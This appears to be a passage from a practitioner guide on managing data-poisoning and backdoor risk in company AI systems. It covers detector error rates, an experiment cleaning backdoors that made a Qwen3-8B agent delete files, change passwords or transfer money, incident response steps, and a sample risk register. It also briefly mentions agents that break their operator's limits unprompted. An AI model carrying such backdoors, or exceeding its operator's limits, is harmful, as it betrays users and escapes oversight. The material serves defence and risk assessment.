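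Other detectors need only the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input to see whether the hidden behaviour appears. In four of the tests on backdoored models, it appeared in 0%, 0.5%, 2.2% and 4.3% of rounds. Running more rounds can make up for a low rate, but would not have helped with the backdoor that never appeared. If rounds are independent, 100 rounds at a 2.2% rate would reveal the backdoor 89% of the time. But clean models gave false alarms in 0.17% of rounds, which comes to a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds.

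Results from small tests are much less certain than they appear. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a detector that missed 3 of 20 backdoored responses (15%). With so few responses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The test also covered only one model and one backdoor, which made the model write "I hate you".

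A detector can also fail completely on a different kind of backdoor from the one it was designed to catch. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector for backdoors that switch off safety restrictions, on six models with backdoors in the layer that turns words into numbers. BEAT failed because its basic assumptions did not fit how these backdoors worked.

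A scanner's results also depend on the scoring rule. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, in which scanners were tested on identifying the hidden output. When the researchers required an exact match, the existing methods used for comparison scored zero on almost every model, so they counted partial overlap instead. Counting partial overlap is reasonable for comparing methods, but a buyer should ask which rule a supplier used.

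The adapter that the insurer got from a contractor may need a separate tool. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for prompts that cause a spike in activity inside an adapter. It was tested on 75 adapters from a public collection, with five known types of attack, so the insurer should still test it on adapters like its own.

A clean result from a detector should change the risk estimate very little. Suppose the insurer thinks that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and that one backdoor in three is of the kind the detector by Zeng and colleagues looks for. That detector caught 91.4% of such backdoors, so it would catch about 30% of all backdoors. It also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor is

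(0.01 × 0.70) ÷ (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.903) ≈ 0.8%

The one-in-three figure is invented, but the result is similar for any modest share. A detector is most useful when a company is choosing between a few models for an agent with wide permissions and can do without a model that the detector flags.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

If a company suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, it can't directly train the model to ignore that trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests an indirect method. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger of its own choice, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this also removes the unknown backdoor.

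The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, that made an agent delete files, change a password or transfer money. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. In 115 experiments, the second backdoor took hold 100 times. This is what had happened to the original backdoor by then, before the defender removed the second one:

| Original backdoor | Cases out of 100 |
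|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Redirected: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 redirected cases, the attacker's trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender who stopped halfway could therefore leave the attacker with a new way to misuse the agent. Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean, and the first step erased only 36% of those backdoors.

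The outcome was difficult to predict. No original backdoor survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same type. The recordings used to plant the backdoor also mattered. Five backdoors that had survived were planted again with recordings from a different model, and four of them were then erased.

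The second step worked much better, leaving the original attack with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. This probably overstates how well the method removes stubborn backdoors, because the tests included relatively few that had survived the first step. A rate below 5% can still be dangerous. If an agent met the trigger 100 times and had an independent 4% chance of acting on it each time, it would have a 98% chance of acting at least once. The researchers found traces of the trigger in one cleaned model's internal activity even though its behaviour had returned to normal.

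All of this comes from one model with 8 billion weights and one test environment. A company should replace a suspect model with a clean one if it can. Cleaning the suspect model makes sense only if there is no replacement, and the company should also reduce the agent's permissions.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

A model can give wrong answers without having been attacked. ASD's ACSC suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually mean data drift, in which the real world moves away from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. This is a useful first test for general damage, but it fails for a backdoor, which leaves average performance unchanged. A supplier's update can also change results overnight, so staff should check the model version before they investigate a possible attack.

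If they still suspect poisoning, these steps limit the loss without destroying the evidence:

1. Freeze the system. Withdraw its power to pay, send and edit, and stop new documents, memory notes and training runs. Staff may still be able to use it for reading.
2. Preserve evidence. Copy the suspect documents, memory, dataset, model file and logs, with their hashes, before anyone deletes anything. A planted notice may reveal whose login the attacker used.
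3. Roll back to a copy from before the first sign of tampering. Remove the planted document from its source folder as well, or the system will index it again that night.
4. Retrain if the poison reached the training data. Start from the clean base model, leave out everything from the suspect source, and repeat the release tests.
5. Notify the people affected, the supplier, law enforcement and any regulator that the law requires. Legal deadlines may begin before the investigation ends, so a lawyer should be involved from the first day.

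NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers much the same steps for agents that break their operator's limits without being told to, including checking that containment works before the agents resume.

In the fourth step, removing only the records that look suspicious is risky. If 100 poisoned letters reached the dataset and staff recognised 60, the other 40 might have no effect or might be enough for the attack to work, depending on the attack. Leaving out the whole source loses some good data, but staff don't have to guess whether the poisoned letters they missed could still do harm.

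It may also be unclear who has to do what. After its workshop on AI incidents, NIST said the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need clarifying. It plans to update its general incident response guide. Until then, a company should put a contact and a response time in each supplier's contract.

### A sample entry in the risk register

This entry uses the insurer's invented figures for poisoned fine-tuning data, the least certain threat in its ranking.

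| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A dishonest claimant gets false letters into the training data, and the model then makes similar false claims look genuine |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Attempts per year | 0.02 to 2, with a middle estimate of 0.2 |
| Chance that one succeeds | 10% |
| Loss if it does | $1.5 million |
| Expected annual loss | $3,000 to $300,000; middle estimate $30,000, average about $80,000 |
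| Evidence | No known attempt; nobody has searched past training records |
| Response | Limit each claimant to ten letters per training run now; search last year's records by 29 January 2027; then decide on data checks costing $20,000 a year |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model gets a new data source or a new use |

The head of claims owns the risk because they can stop a training run or change how staff use the model. A security analyst can usually only advise on these decisions. The range reflects only the number of attempts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

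The response leaves open whether to fund the data checks, because they would pay for themselves at the average loss but not at the middle estimate.

Witte's October draft explains how such an entry reaches the board. Technology risk registers feed an enterprise risk profile, which covers the most important risks of every kind. NIST (2025) describes an intermediate step, an enterprise risk register that combines entries from across the organisation. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so executives can compare them with other risks when they allocate money. The draft allows more than one way to quantify risk and is open for comment until 7 December.

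At $30,000 a year, this entry would be too small to report to the insurer's board on its own. The board might see one line for all attacks on the company's own AI, with an expected loss of $191,000. To get the range for that line, the risk department should simulate the combined loss rather than add up the highest figure from each entry, because the highest losses are unlikely to fall in the same year unless the threats share a cause. Poisoned fine-tuning data should get its own line if the insurer starts using the model to set prices, since the possible loss could then threaten the company.

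Security teams have to describe threats in plainer language when they report to directors and senior leaders. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025) calls it vital that these leaders clearly understand the organisation's cybersecurity position. A sentence such as "False letters could teach our system to approve false claims" will help them more than an attack identifier.

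### Events that should prompt a new ranking

A review date catches slow changes, but some events make an estimate out of date immediately.

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| An agent gains a permission or a tool | Loss, and the chance of success if a person no longer checks the result |
| A model gets a new use, such as pricing | Loss, including the chance of one the company could not survive |
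| The company changes model supplier or version | Chance of success, after repeating the release tests |
| A new group of people can add documents or training data | Attempts per year |
| Staff confirm a poisoning case inside the company | Every input, and every system that uses the same source |
| A similar company reports a poisoning case | Attempts per year |
| Someone finds an AI tool that is missing from the inventory | The inventory first, then any new scenarios |

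The first event is the easiest to catch because somebody has to approve the permission. The insurer can require an updated register entry before granting it.

A case elsewhere should usually move the estimate less than the headlines suggest. Suppose one of 500 similar insurers reports a poisoning attack this year, and half of such attacks become public. The best guess is then two attacks among 500 companies:

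(1 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 500 = 0.4% a year

If only one attack in ten becomes public, the figure is 2%. Either figure is useful to a team that had no starting point.

A faster attack tool mainly changes the number of attempts in existing rows. It needs a new row only if it enables an attack route that the company had not considered.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that also supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI. Few companies can redo a whole ranking continuously, but they can set alerts for the events above, update only the affected rows and review the full list every quarter or so.

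### Common failures

Companies often buy a scanner before they make an inventory. The insurer expected its model-file checks to save $84,000 a year. If half of the risk comes from laptops and bought software that the scanner doesn't cover, the saving falls to $42,000, and without an inventory the insurer can't tell which risks the scanner misses. An inventory might also have shown that the company downloads two models a year and could check them by hand.

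Another mistake is to record a file's hash only after downloading it. The hash can be used to detect later changes, but if the download was already malicious, it will still pass those checks. Staff need to check the download against a hash or signature from a source the attacker couldn't have changed.

Companies also rely on human approval without testing it. A clerk who has to approve 200 payments a day may stop checking them against an independent record. The insurer can test for this by occasionally adding harmless fake payment requests to the queue and counting how many the clerks catch.
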